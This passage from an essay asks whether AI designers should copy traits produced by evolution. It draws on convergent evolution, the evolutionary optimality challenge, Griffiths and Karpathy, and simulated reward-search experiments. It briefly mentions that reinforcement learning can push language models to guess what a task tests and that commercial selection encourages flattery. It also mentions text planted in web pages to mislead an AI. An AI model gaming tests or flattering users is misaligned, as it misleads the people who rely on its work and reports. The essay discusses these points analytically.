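Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, can be strong evidence of adaptation. Sharks, tunas and dolphins all have streamlined bodies, and it is hard to explain the likeness without selection for fast swimming. But Losos warns that similar animals may also evolve the same trait because they develop in similar ways. In salamanders, the number of toes depends partly on the number of cells in the growing limb. Many species have gone from five toes to four as they evolved smaller bodies or larger cells, which leave fewer cells in the limb, so the repeated loss of a toe doesn't show that four toes are better.

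Camera eyes are a much better case. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light sensors. Both lineages then evolved an eye with an adjustable pupil and a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Optics explains the resemblance, because any animal that needs a sharp, bright image has to gather light and focus it.

The differences between the two eyes are just as useful to an engineer. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Humans focus by changing the shape of the lens, and octopuses by moving it. A camera designer should copy the lens but has no reason to copy the blind spot. The two eyes did not evolve fully independently, though,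 since both lineages inherited light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that guide eye growth.

Complex cognition also appears in distant lineages. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. Scrub jays, from the same family, hide food and may move it later if another bird was watching. Chimpanzees strip stems to fish for termites, and octopuses learn to open jars. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, and the octopus lineage split from theirs much earlier. Ape brains have a layered cortex, crow brains have densely packed clusters of cells instead, and more than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Flexible problem-solving evidently doesn't require one particular layout of neurons.

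It is harder to say what selected for this intelligence. One popular hypothesis is that it evolved because it helped animals keep track of companions and rivals, which fits apes and many members of the crow family. But octopuses are mostly solitary, usually live for only a year or two, and get no care from their parents after hatching, so living in groups can't be necessary for this kind of intelligence. It may also have been selected because it helped animals find varied and hidden food or, in the case of soft-bodied octopuses, outwit predators. Three lineages are too few to separate these causes, and more than one may have contributed.

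"Complex cognition" is also a looser category than "camera eye". As an example of misleading resemblance, Losos describes some prehistoric plants, related to today's clubmosses, that looked like trees but lacked the tissues that hold a modern tree up for long, so they probably grew tall only late in life, to reproduce. Two animals that pass the same puzzle test may likewise be doing different things. Still, the octopus is useful evidence against the idea that an AI system needs social drives to be clever. Because the octopus is solitary, it provides little evidence about whether an AI system needs those drives to treat people well.

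### Humans as a sample of one

Comparative evidence is unavailable for traits that only humans have, such as full language and technology that accumulates over many generations. All people inherited these traits from the same ancestors, so they count as one case. The human lineage also evolved upright walking, sparse body hair, long childhoods and unusually large brains. With no second lineage to compare, researchers can't easily tell which of these made language possible, which followed from it and which merely happened alongside it.

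The magazine Natural History describes evolutionary biology as an inductive science, which draws its general principles from many case studies. A single case can't show which traits in a combination are necessary. For example, if human intelligence and guilt evolved together, that is only weak evidence that an intelligent machine would need guilt.

Researchers can partly get around this by breaking a human trait into components. Songbirds and parrots learn their calls, as children learn speech, and marmosets share the care of their young. These comparisons provide evidence about vocal learning or shared care separately, but little about how the whole human combination works.

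Even good evidence of selection may leave the trait's function open. Suppose biologists are 95 per cent sure that selection favoured a human trait. If it did, they put the chance that it was for finding food at 30 per cent and for outmanoeuvring rivals at 70 per cent. For a designer who wants a machine that searches well, the chance that the trait evolved for a relevant purpose is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29 per cent. More evidence of selection alone could raise this to at most 30 per cent, while proof that the trait evolved for finding food would raise it to 100 per cent.

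What a trait was selected for also affects what a designer should copy. If intelligence evolved mainly for finding food, the parts worth studying are memory and planning. If it evolved mainly for competing with companions, it may include an ability to deceive them.

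## Whether the AI faces the same constraints

A trait that solves a problem for animals can be useless to a machine that doesn't face the problem or can solve it with fewer resources. So we need to check the second premise separately, and we can use a test devised for medicine.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg wanted to know when doctors could hope to improve a healthy body. Treatments often fail even when they only have to repair damage, so it seems rash to tinker with a working organ that nobody fully understands. They turned this worry into a question, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have people not evolved that way already? They accept three kinds of answer:

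- Changed tradeoffs: selection fitted the body to one environment, and people now live in another. Fitting winter tyres to a car takes far less skill than designing the car.
- Value discordance: selection favoured reproduction, and people want other things as well. A mechanic who could never design a BMW could still turn one into a container for rainwater. A drug that made people more compassionate might pass the test in this way.
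- Evolutionary restrictions: selection could not produce the change, or has not had time to, but people with the right tools can.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, kept all three answers, renaming the first "altered tradeoffs" and the third "evolutionary incapacity". If one of them clearly fits, the wisdom of nature is no longer a reason to reject the change, although it may still have side effects. If none fits, the change probably has a hidden drawback. For example, mice genetically engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. If nobody has any idea why the trait evolved, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution. If several explanations compete, they suggest weighing them by their probabilities.

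A designer who wants to give an AI system a trait that animals have can apply the test in reverse, by asking why animals have this trait and not some alternative. The trait is worth copying only to the extent that none of the three answers explains it. For instance, saving energy is not a reason to give an AI something like sleep, but protecting old memories may be.

Doctors who don't know why people have a trait should hesitate to remove it, because other parts of the body may depend on it. In the reversed test, the AI system lacks the trait, so none of its parts depend on it, and a designer who doesn't know why the trait evolved has very little reason to add it.

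### Energy, birth and other changed tradeoffs

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, leaving less for everything else. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 per cent of a resting body's energy. A larger brain would have meant a smaller gut, for example, or more hours spent looking for food. In newborns the brain uses 60 per cent of the energy, so the child competes with its mother for nutrients.

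A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, about 19 of them in the brain. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. Its operator still wants to save electricity, so a trait that lets a brain do the same work with less energy may be worth copying. But some traits, such as settling for a rough guess, save energy by doing less work. There is much less reason to copy these where a better answer is worth more than the extra electricity.

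Birth imposed another limit on brain size. Walking upright constrains the width of the birth canal, which constrained the size of a newborn's head. Human brains could have grown more after birth, but a longer period of helplessness was very risky in the ancestral environment. Caesarean sections have since relaxed the limit on head size at birth, and safer childhoods have made a longer period of helplessness less risky.

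Neither limit applies in a data centre. Engineers can spread one network over thousands of chips, and a model doesn't have to survive predators while it is being trained. The closest thing to a limit on size is the time chips spend exchanging data. Brains have this problem too, because long nerve fibres are slow and take up space. An engineer may therefore learn more from how a brain arranges its wiring than from how it fits into a skull.

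Bostrom and Sandberg also describe how the demands on human minds have changed. An ancestor who kept noticing movements at the edge of vision was more likely to spot a predator, but the same alertness makes it harder for an office worker to concentrate on a page for hours. An AI system has no predators, but one that reads web pages may come across text planted to mislead it, so it may need some watchfulness too. A designer therefore has to look for new constraints as well as rule out old ones.

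Sometimes the tradeoff behind a trait is hard to see. In the placebo effect, people recover faster because they believe they are getting treatment. One explanation for why the body doesn't always heal this fast is that healing takes a lot of energy. A fever, for instance, raises a person's resting energy use by 13 per cent for each degree. The body may therefore hold back until regular meals, company or a doctor's attention suggest that it can spare the energy. Someone who built a similar habit of holding back into a machine, assuming it must be useful because it evolved, might be copying a precaution against hunger, which a machine doesn't face.

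### What selection could not build

Bostrom and Sandberg divide evolutionary restrictions into fundamental inability, local optima and lag.

Evolution's fundamental inability to build some things comes from its materials. Cells build with proteins, which work in water and exert only weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes. Animals therefore could not evolve diamond teeth, or silicon chips in their brains. Some features of minds may be ways of coping with such limits. If an octopus has so many neurons in its arms because nerves are too slow to send everything through a central brain, a robot with fast wiring has less need for that arrangement.

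Bostrom and Sandberg add that this answer doesn't hold just because evolution lacked one particular means. For example, the absence of silicon doesn't explain why people lack better memories, because selection might have improved memory with ordinary neurons.

A local optimum is a design that any small change would make worse, although a large change might make it better. The human appendix may be an example. It easily becomes infected, and this was often fatal before surgery existed, so people might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection could not shrink it gradually. The blind spot in vertebrate eyes probably persists for a similar reason.

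Sexual reproduction creates another trap. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. As an illustration, let reproductive success be 1 for people with one copy, 0.9 for people with none and 0.1 for people with two. Selection then holds the gene at a frequency of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10 per cent.

At that frequency, 81 per cent of people have no copy, 18 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two, and average success is 0.91. If everyone had one copy, the average would be 1, but only for one generation, because a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none. An engineer doesn't have this problem, since every machine can have the same parts.

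Competition can also preserve traits that are bad for a species. Peahens prefer males with long tails, so a peacock that grew a shorter one would fail to mate, even though the whole species might do better if every tail were shorter. A company that controls every copy of a model doesn't face this constraint, because it can change them all at once. Designers should therefore be wary of copying traits that animals keep only because their rivals have them.

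Lag is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each copy of a mutation raises reproductive success by a fraction *s*. If *p* is the mutation's share of the population, each generation multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by about 1 + *s*. The number of generations it needs to rise from a starting share *p*₀ to one half is then roughly

ln[(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀] / *s*.

For a starting share of 0.01 per cent, the logarithm is about 9.2. An advantage of 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years each. An advantage of 10 per cent takes about 92 generations, or 2,300 years. These are Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, but they call the mutation recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, which appears to be a slip. A recessive mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent would need about 10 million generations, because at first almost nobody has two copies.

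Many human traits may persist only because selection has not had time to remove them. Farming began roughly 10,000 years, or 400 generations, ago. In that time, a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage would have gone from 0.01 per cent of the population to 0.015 per cent. Even the ability to digest milk as an adult, which selection has favoured for 5,000 to 10,000 years, has reached only about 35 per cent of adults. A developer can retrain a model within months, and so has no reason to copy traits that persist only because selection is slow.

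Some philosophers think even this test overestimates evolution. In *Breaking evolution's chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2011) rejected the view that natural selection is like a master engineer whose designs are the best possible, both functionally and morally. In a 2014 chapter with almost the same title, they argued that constraints severely limit how far unplanned genetic change can produce what people rightly value, including their own survival.

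Bostrom and colleagues replied that they use the engineer only as a metaphor, and that their test is meant to find where the metaphor fails. They added that overestimating evolution makes the test too strict. It will reject some good changes to the body, but a change that passes deserves extra confidence.

This defence is sound for medicine, where overestimating evolution makes a doctor too cautious about altering the human body. It fails for the argument from evolution, because an AI designer who overestimates evolution will be too quick to copy the human body. Powell and Buchanan's criticism therefore damages the reversed test more than the original.

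### Limited time, computation and communication

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) identifies three constraints on thinking itself, as opposed to constraints on the body such as food and the birth canal. People have limited time to learn, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy what is in one brain into another. Griffiths's rule for AI, which is close to the second premise, is that we might want machines to share a property of human intelligence when they face the same constraints.

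Limited time explains why people learn from so few examples. They had to recognise dangers such as tigers without seeing thousands of them first, and even a whole lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. People therefore need strong inductive biases, which are whatever besides the data leads a learner to one conclusion over another. Machines have needed these biases less because they can learn from much more data. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as much as one person could say in 5,000 years of nonstop talking. Griffiths noted that collecting more data is often easier than designing a good bias.

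That was in 2020. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the supply of data for pretraining is "very clearly finite". If developers run short of text, their models will face a constraint more like the human one, and how people learn will become more relevant to AI. The second premise can therefore become true, or stop being true, as the technology develops.

Limited communication between people explains teaching, writing and much of culture. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope pointed out that people learn far faster within their lifetimes than their species evolves, but that each generation passes on only a fraction of what it learned. At two updates a second, Pope's conservative figure for the brain, a person would make about 1.6 billion updates in 25 years, while the genome goes through one round of selection. A developer can copy a trained network in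 full, so identical models don't need to teach one another. But networks with different designs can't simply exchange parameters, so one has to learn from the other's output, which is much more like teaching.

Griffiths argues that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. Human experts have found some moves by Go programs alien because they could not see what immediate goal the moves served.

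Subgoals are a good test of this account. Suppose a problem offers 10 choices at each of 20 steps. Planning straight to the end could mean checking 10²⁰ sequences, which would take about 3,200 years on a computer that checks a billion per second. Given a useful halfway point, the computer can search for a route to that point and then for a route from there to the end. Each search covers 10¹⁰ sequences, so the two together take 20 seconds. Griffiths is right that unlimited computation would make subgoals unnecessary, but no data centre has enough for problems that grow this way. Because AI also has limited computation, subgoals are worth copying.

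The human version of the trait is another matter. The fastest people solve a Rubik's cube in around 50 moves, using intermediate goals and a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. No position actually needs more than 20 moves. People accept the longer route because they can learn the method from a short booklet. A machine with more memory and speed can afford larger steps and a shorter solution. Griffiths describes this balance with a theory called rational metareasoning, in which a thinker chooses the computation *c* that maximises

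max over *a* of E*c*[*u* | *a*] − cost(*c*).

Here *a* is an action, *u* is how good the outcome is, and E*c* is the thinker's estimate after doing the computation. The formula is the same for people and machines. But when computation takes fewer resources, the best amount of it usually rises, and human shortcuts are no longer the best ones.

Few machines face all three limits at once. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which might face them all because it has little power and a slow connection to Earth, and must make decisions without waiting for instructions. A chatbot in a data centre is much less likely to have a human-like mind.

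### Animals and language models

While Griffiths compared the problems they have to solve, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, compared the processes that produce people and machines. Karpathy wrote that today's language-model research summons "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, rather than building animals.

Karpathy's essay *The space of minds*, from that November, listed the pressures on animals and on language models. Animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, and selection gave them fear, anger, and drives for status and reproduction. Social life made them devote much of their brainpower to friends, enemies and alliances, and the need to explore gave them curiosity and play. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving set problems, which encourages them to guess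 what a task is really testing. Finally, in what Karpathy calls "commercial evolution", companies try out different versions on users and keep the ones that people return to, which encourages flattery.

If this is right, the second premise fails for many of the traits people propose to copy. A model that loses nothing when a conversation ends has no obvious use for a fear of death. Karpathy also uses the contrast to explain why models can be very good at one task and poor at a similar one. An animal that fails at any of its tasks may die, so selection favors competence at all of them, whereas failing at many tasks does not eliminate a model.

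The lists are an experienced researcher's summary, though, not a measurement. The consequences of failure also differ only in degree, since animals survive most of their failures and companies withdraw models that fail badly enough. And different pressures can produce similar traits. Animals track what others believe because they live among allies and rivals, while a language model may learn to do so because it helps predict the next line of a conversation. A designer can use these pressures to predict which traits a model will have, but still needs to check what the model has learned.

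Karpathy acknowledged that developers might gradually tune their ghosts to be more like animals, so designers partly choose the constraints an AI faces. For example, they could give a model a body it has to protect, and it would then have a use for something like fear. But this is a reason to add fear only if they had some other reason to give it the body.

### Ancient skills and recent ones

Sutskever thinks people may have inherited their skill at seeing and moving, but not their skill at mathematics. This distinction gives a general criterion by which people probably have a better way of learning if they are very good at learning something recent. He told Patel that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen very little of the world, and he attributed this to vision that evolution had prepared. He was less sure whether skill at language is inherited,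 and based his argument mainly on mathematics and programming.

The two explanations lead to different advice. Inherited knowledge about moving and seeing suits a particular kind of body and world, and engineers can often replace it with more training data. A better way of learning would help any machine that has to learn from little data.

Estimates of how fast evolution works support Sutskever's claim about mathematics. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations. In that time, a mutation that improved written calculation and gave a 1 per cent advantage would have spread from 0.01 per cent of the population to only 0.09 per cent. Bostrom and Sandberg also cite an estimate that selection can add only a few bits of information to the genome per generation. At three bits per generation, that would be 660 bits, about as much as a line of text. Selection can act faster on variants that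 are already common, so an evolved talent for algebra is possible, but a complicated one is unlikely.

However, a recent skill can draw on ancient knowledge. Reading relies largely on the brain circuits that handle speech, and circuits for numbers are closely linked to those for objects in space. People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people, and probably dropped versions they found too awkward. A child who learns arithmetic quickly may therefore benefit from an inherited sense of space and centuries of improvements in how people write numbers.

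There is a deeper problem, which is that a general way of learning can itself be something inherited. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, another of Patel's guests, suggested that evolution may have encoded a curriculum for the brain, specifying what its different parts need to learn. Griffiths describes a method of machine learning that shows how this could work. An outer loop, corresponding to evolution, looks for a starting point θ for a network's parameters. An inner loop, corresponding to a lifetime, takes one learning step from θ on each task *t*:

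φ*t* = θ − α∇L*t*(θ).

L*t* is the error on the task, ∇L*t* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop adjusts θ to minimize the total error after the step, Σ L*t*(φ*t*). The learning rule is ordinary, and the network learns new tasks quickly because of where it starts. If the training tasks were varied enough, it may also learn quickly on a task that was not among them. Human skill at mathematics could have the same explanation. So Sutskever's criterion can count against inherited knowledge of a particular subject, but not against an inherited readiness to learn.

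The amount of data that people and models use doesn't settle the matter either. Patel estimated in June 2026 that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. But some of that difference may arise because models have to learn what people inherit through evolution. A fairer test would be to teach an educated adult and a fully trained model an invented game, unlike anything in human history or the model's training text, and count the examples each needed. If the adult still needed far fewer, the explanation would have to be a better learning rule or a better starting point.

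Engineers could use either a learning rule or a starting point, but would have to look for them in different places. They might find a learning rule by studying how neurons change as a person practises. A starting point evolved over an enormous number of lifetimes, so engineers would need an outer loop of their own to find one. They already have a rough outer loop in pretraining, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

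## Whether selection aimed at what designers want

Natural selection kept traits that spread genes, but designers have other purposes, so the third premise needs its own argument.

Bostrom and Sandberg see "considerable overlap" between what people value and what raises fitness, or reproductive success. Good eyesight helped people's ancestors survive, and musical talent helped them attract mates. But selection can also favor traits that make their bearers miserable. Anxiety, boredom, status envy and romantic heartache cause a great deal of suffering, yet they may all have helped people reproduce. Selection can also favor traits that harm other people, and sociopathy is one of them if Mealey is right.

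### A drug that increases compassion

Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. Bostrom and Sandberg ask of any enhancement why people have not already evolved to be that way. Selection could probably have made people more compassionate, because the body could presumably have evolved to make a substance with the same effect as the drug. More compassion must therefore have lowered fitness in the ancestral environment.

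Selection may have limited human compassion for several reasons. A very compassionate person could not credibly threaten savage retaliation. Such a person would also tend to spare defeated enemies, who might come back and win, and would help people in need more than was needed to earn return favours or the group's acceptance.

The compassionate person bears these disadvantages, while other people benefit because there are fewer reprisals, enemies are spared and the needy get help. The drug could therefore be good for society for the same reasons that it would have been bad for fitness. This doesn't depend on any change in conditions. Even in the ancestral environment, a band of hunter-gatherers might have gained from having one unusually compassionate member, although the compassion reduced that member's fitness.

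Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's level of compassion, *c*, changes their fitness by 4*c* − *c*². Selection then favours *c* = 2, which maximises that person's fitness. If compassion also benefits other people by 6*c*, the total for everyone is 10*c* − *c*², so the best level overall is 5. If the benefit to others were only 2*c*, the best level would be 3. If compassion did others more harm than good, at −2*c*, the best level would be 1. Selection produces a level of 2 in all three cases because it ignores the effect on others (leaving aside relatives).

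So even if compassion is a good trait for an AI system, the human level of it is no evidence for the right level. The reasons people stopped at that level are more informative. If Bostrom and Sandberg have identified the drawbacks of greater compassion correctly, designers should probably aim higher, but they would need to check whether each drawback applies to the system they are building. For example, a program that defends a hospital's network should not spare attackers who will come back.

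### The optimal reward problem

Compassion is one drive among many, and a designer might want to copy the whole set. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked out a general way to ask which drives serve a given end. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), wrote it as an equation:

R* = argmax over R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P(E) and h ~ ⟨A(R), E⟩.

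The symbols have these meanings:

- R is a reward function, and R* is the best one among those available. "Argmax" means the choice of R that makes the quantity after it as large as possible.
- E is an environment, and P(E) gives the probability that an agent will live in each possible environment.
- A is the agent, including its senses, its memory and its way of learning. A(R) is the same agent when it learns from the reward function R.
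- h is the agent's history, meaning everything it observes and does during its life in E.
- F(h) is the fitness of that life, as a single number. It could be the number of offspring.
- 𝔼 is the average over many lives. It is needed because both the environment and the events of a life involve chance.

A researcher can solve the problem with brute force, testing each reward function on agents over many lifetimes and keeping the one that gives them the highest average fitness. The search over reward functions captures what is true in every environment, for example that food is good, while each agent learns what is true only in its own environment, such as where the food is.

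The obvious candidate for R is fitness itself, which would reward an animal for each offspring and nothing else. R* can't do worse than this candidate, because it is chosen from a set that includes it. R* often does much better, because an agent has to learn from its rewards within one lifetime. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that only an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting nothing but descendants.

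R* depends on F, P(E) and A, so changing any of them can change R*. Human drives are at best an approximate solution for one combination, in which F is inclusive fitness, P(E) is the ancestral environment and A is a human brain. An AI system differs in all three.

### Simulated thirst and play

Singh and colleagues tested the idea with simulated animals on a grid of 36 squares. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. An animal's fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

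The best reward function gave a hungry animal −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Under some reward functions, the animals were thirsty far less of the time but spent so much effort drinking that they ate too little.

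Which reward function wins depends on F. If the researchers had wanted animals that were rarely thirsty, one of these losing reward functions would have won, with the same agent in the same world.

Another experiment varied when food was available in a grid with boxes in two corners. Food in a closed box escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Among 54,000 reward functions, the best ones in both versions gave a hungry animal more reward for opening a box, whether or not it held food, than for being in other hungry states. In the second version, animals with such a reward played with the empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, while animals rewarded only for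 eating still had to learn.

The two versions called for different amounts of this reward. When food was always there, a hungry animal earned 0.12 more reward for opening one box while the other was closed than for leaving both closed. When the food came late, the difference was only 0.04. These figures come from a coarse search, so their exact sizes mean little. Natural selection also doesn't try every candidate in turn. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) came closer to it by simulating agents that inherit slightly mutated reward functions from their parents and die of hunger or old age. It examined how different environments lead to different rewards.

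### Food two steps away

A small example shows the dependence on the agent's own limits. Suppose food lies two steps from where an agent starts. At each step the agent can move forward or stay still. Reaching the food earns a reward of 1 and puts the agent back at the start. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99.

An agent that looks only one step ahead sees no reward at the start for either moving or staying, so it chooses at random. On average it needs two tries to reach the halfway point and one more step to reach the food, which makes three steps per meal, or about 200 meals in 600 steps. If reaching the halfway point also earns a reward of 0.1, moving is better than staying, so the agent always moves and eats 300 meals.

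An agent that looks two steps ahead values moving at 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and staying at 0, and it eats 300 meals without any extra reward. The extra reward raises these values to 1.09 and 0.099. Moving is still worth more, so the agent behaves as before and eats the same 300 meals.

An extra reward can also do harm. If the agents received 1.5 for every step they spent at the halfway point, both would stay there and never eat.

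Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found this pattern in a larger task. A simulated bird moved among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers could also reward the bird for doing things it had not done recently, a simple form of curiosity.

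The bird moved at random when it did no planning, and the reward made no difference. The reward helped greatly at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. It stopped helping at eight steps or more, because the bird could plan all the way to the worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits never gains from having goals different from its designer's.

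Curiosity can make up for poor senses and memory too. Singh and colleagues gave the bird unlimited planning but let it detect the worm only when it was standing on the worm. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, which put far more weight on novelty than on eating, the bird ate 408.7.

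Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for longer and added a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. It ate about 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best reward. Better memory therefore helped more than curiosity. When a human drive makes up for short foresight or poor memory, designers may do better to give the machine the missing ability than to copy the drive.

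However, a new environment doesn't always require new drives. Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird in two other worlds, one with a dark room where it could not tell two positions apart and one with a fan that blew it away from the worm. In both, the best reward function included a penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing. In the dark room, the reward function tuned for the fan worked as well as the one tuned for the dark room, at about 0.09 worms per step. In the fan world, the one tuned for the dark room did only about 3 per cent worse than the one tuned for the fan. A drive can evidently carry over to a new world if the agent has the same weakness there and the aim is unchanged. This supports copying drives in some cases, but the bird and the aim were the same in both worlds, and an AI system usually differs from people in both respects.

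### Habituation and comparison

People get used to good things and compare what they have with what they think they should have. Both habits make them less happy, so they are good examples of traits that might have served fitness at the expense of the individual. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward approach to test whether the habits help a learner. Their agents learned from the reward

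f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the reward set by the task, Q is what the agent has learned to expect from the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The middle term represents habituation by making a success worth less once the agent expects it. The last term represents comparison by making any outcome below ρ a loss.

In a grid of 49 squares, an agent earned 1 for every step it spent on the food. Over a life of 2,500 steps, agents that learned from this task reward alone earned about 1,322, while agents that learned from comparison alone earned 2,097. Each empty square fell short of what the comparison agents measured it against, so its value dropped below that of squares they had not yet visited, and they moved on. The other agents valued every empty square at zero and wandered until they happened to find the food.

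Habituation helped when the food moved. If an agent expects to earn 1 on every future step and discounts each step by 0.99, the value of its square approaches 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and the agent takes a long time to unlearn that value when the food disappears. If it compares its reward with an aspiration of 0.95, it earns only 0.05 per step and the value approaches 5. Adding habituation at full weight lowers the value to about 1.04, and the agent soon leaves. In lives of 5,000 steps with food that moved every 1,250, agents earned 840 from the task reward alone, 2,669 with comparison, and 2,846 with both comparison and habituation.

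Dubey and colleagues used f as a rough measure of how happy an agent was at each moment. On this measure, agents with very low aspirations were happy but did badly, while the most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. In one task, agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. The best strategy, raising the aspiration at every step, earned about 7 per cent more than learning without comparison, but the agent became less and less satisfied. When the ten options were fixed and nearly equal, comparison made the agents unhappier and did not increase their earnings.

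Aspirations that are too high can also spoil learning. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, one agent came to value the starting squares so little that it avoided the food next to it and took a roundabout route.

These results have limits as an account of people. "Happiness" in the simulations is only a number in a program. The aspiration level might come from watching one's neighbours, but here the researchers set it, and no agent compared itself with another.

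A designer may be able to get the same benefits without the dissatisfaction. When the ten options were fixed but clearly different, the best agents with comparison earned about 4,796, against 4,384 for agents without it. A standard algorithm that favours options whose rewards are still uncertain earned 4,876 without an aspiration level. But that algorithm assumes that rewards stay the same, and agents with comparison overtook it after the rewards suddenly changed. So comparison is useful to a simple learner in a changing world, but designers of a more sophisticated learner should try other methods first. Designers also usually want a system to stop when it has finished its task, which may be another reason to avoid an aspiration level that keeps rising.

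### Copying human drives as a set

A designer who copied every human drive would get envy and jealousy along with compassion and curiosity. Sarma and Hay's proposal to start a learning system with mammalian values has this problem, because those values include aggression towards rivals.

Choosing only the attractive drives avoids part of the problem, but drives work in combination. In the experiment with food and water, a penalty for thirst helped only when it was small enough to leave time for eating. Human curiosity likewise operates alongside fear, hunger and fatigue. The same amount of curiosity might be far too much for a machine without them. The designer would have to find the right amount by experiment, using the human amount only as a first guess.

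This objection may seem to prove too much, because designers are human and selection shaped their values too. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, an essay on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, looks to evolutionary psychology for a scientific definition of "human values". It argues that such a definition should ideally also explain when people are likely to be wrong about what they value, for example in conditions unlike those they evolved in.

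Evolution may well help predict what people want. But people who use contraception clearly don't want what evolution selected for, and people may also reject some of their evolved values for the reasons Dale and Saad give. Understanding human evolution could therefore help designers choose F, but it gives them no reason to set F equal to fitness.

### Selection for cooperation

The third premise is easier to defend for social traits. People's ancestors depended on one another, so treating others well often helped spread one's own genes. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) takes the view that morality evolved as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Designers also want AI systems that keep promises, share fairly and don't cheat. If selection favoured a human trait because it made people good partners, the third premise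 is much more plausible for that trait than for jealousy.

But selection favours cooperation only as far as it benefits the cooperator or the cooperator's relatives. Suppose keeping a promise lowers fitness by 2 units and getting caught breaking it lowers fitness by 10. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, selection favours keeping the promise when 10*p* > 2, that is, when *p* is above 20 per cent. Designers want an AI system to keep its promises even when nobody would notice a broken one. Similarly, one of the disadvantages of compassion that Bostrom and Sandberg list is helping people who can offer nothing in return.

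People can evolve to be more honest than this calculation suggests, because they can't always tell when they would get caught. Suppose the risk of getting caught is 90 per cent in half of all cases and 10 per cent in the other half. Someone who can't tell the cases apart faces an average risk of 50 per cent and does best by always keeping promises, so a general dislike of cheating would serve them well. If they could tell the cases apart, they would gain by cheating whenever the risk was 10 per cent.

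This repeats the two-step example, with conscience in place of the extra reward. If human conscience evolved partly because people are poor judges of risk, its evolution gives little reason to expect selection to favour honesty in a much better judge. A conscience may still be a good trait to build into an AI system, but the designers would have to want it for its own sake and make sure training preserved it.

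How much people cooperate also varies with circumstances. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* cites experiments in which people rejected unfair offers less often as the sum grew, and takes such results as evidence that cooperation increases with wealth. If so, even when selection favoured a trait because it helped people cooperate, there is no single human level of that trait for designers to copy.

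Designers could instead use the same search for good drives but supply their own F. They could score what happens to everyone an agent affects, so that sparing an enemy or helping a stranger would count in favour of compassion. The search would find whatever drives raised that score, including any that raised it in ways the designers had not intended, so the results would be only as good as the designers' description of what they want.

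## Whether a mechanism works outside the brain it evolved in

The fourth premise is that researchers can identify the mechanism behind a trait and that this mechanism will have the same effect in an AI system. This premise is hardest to support for social traits, because people can see a child's behaviour and upbringing but not the brain circuits that connect them.

### Kind parents and a detached lever

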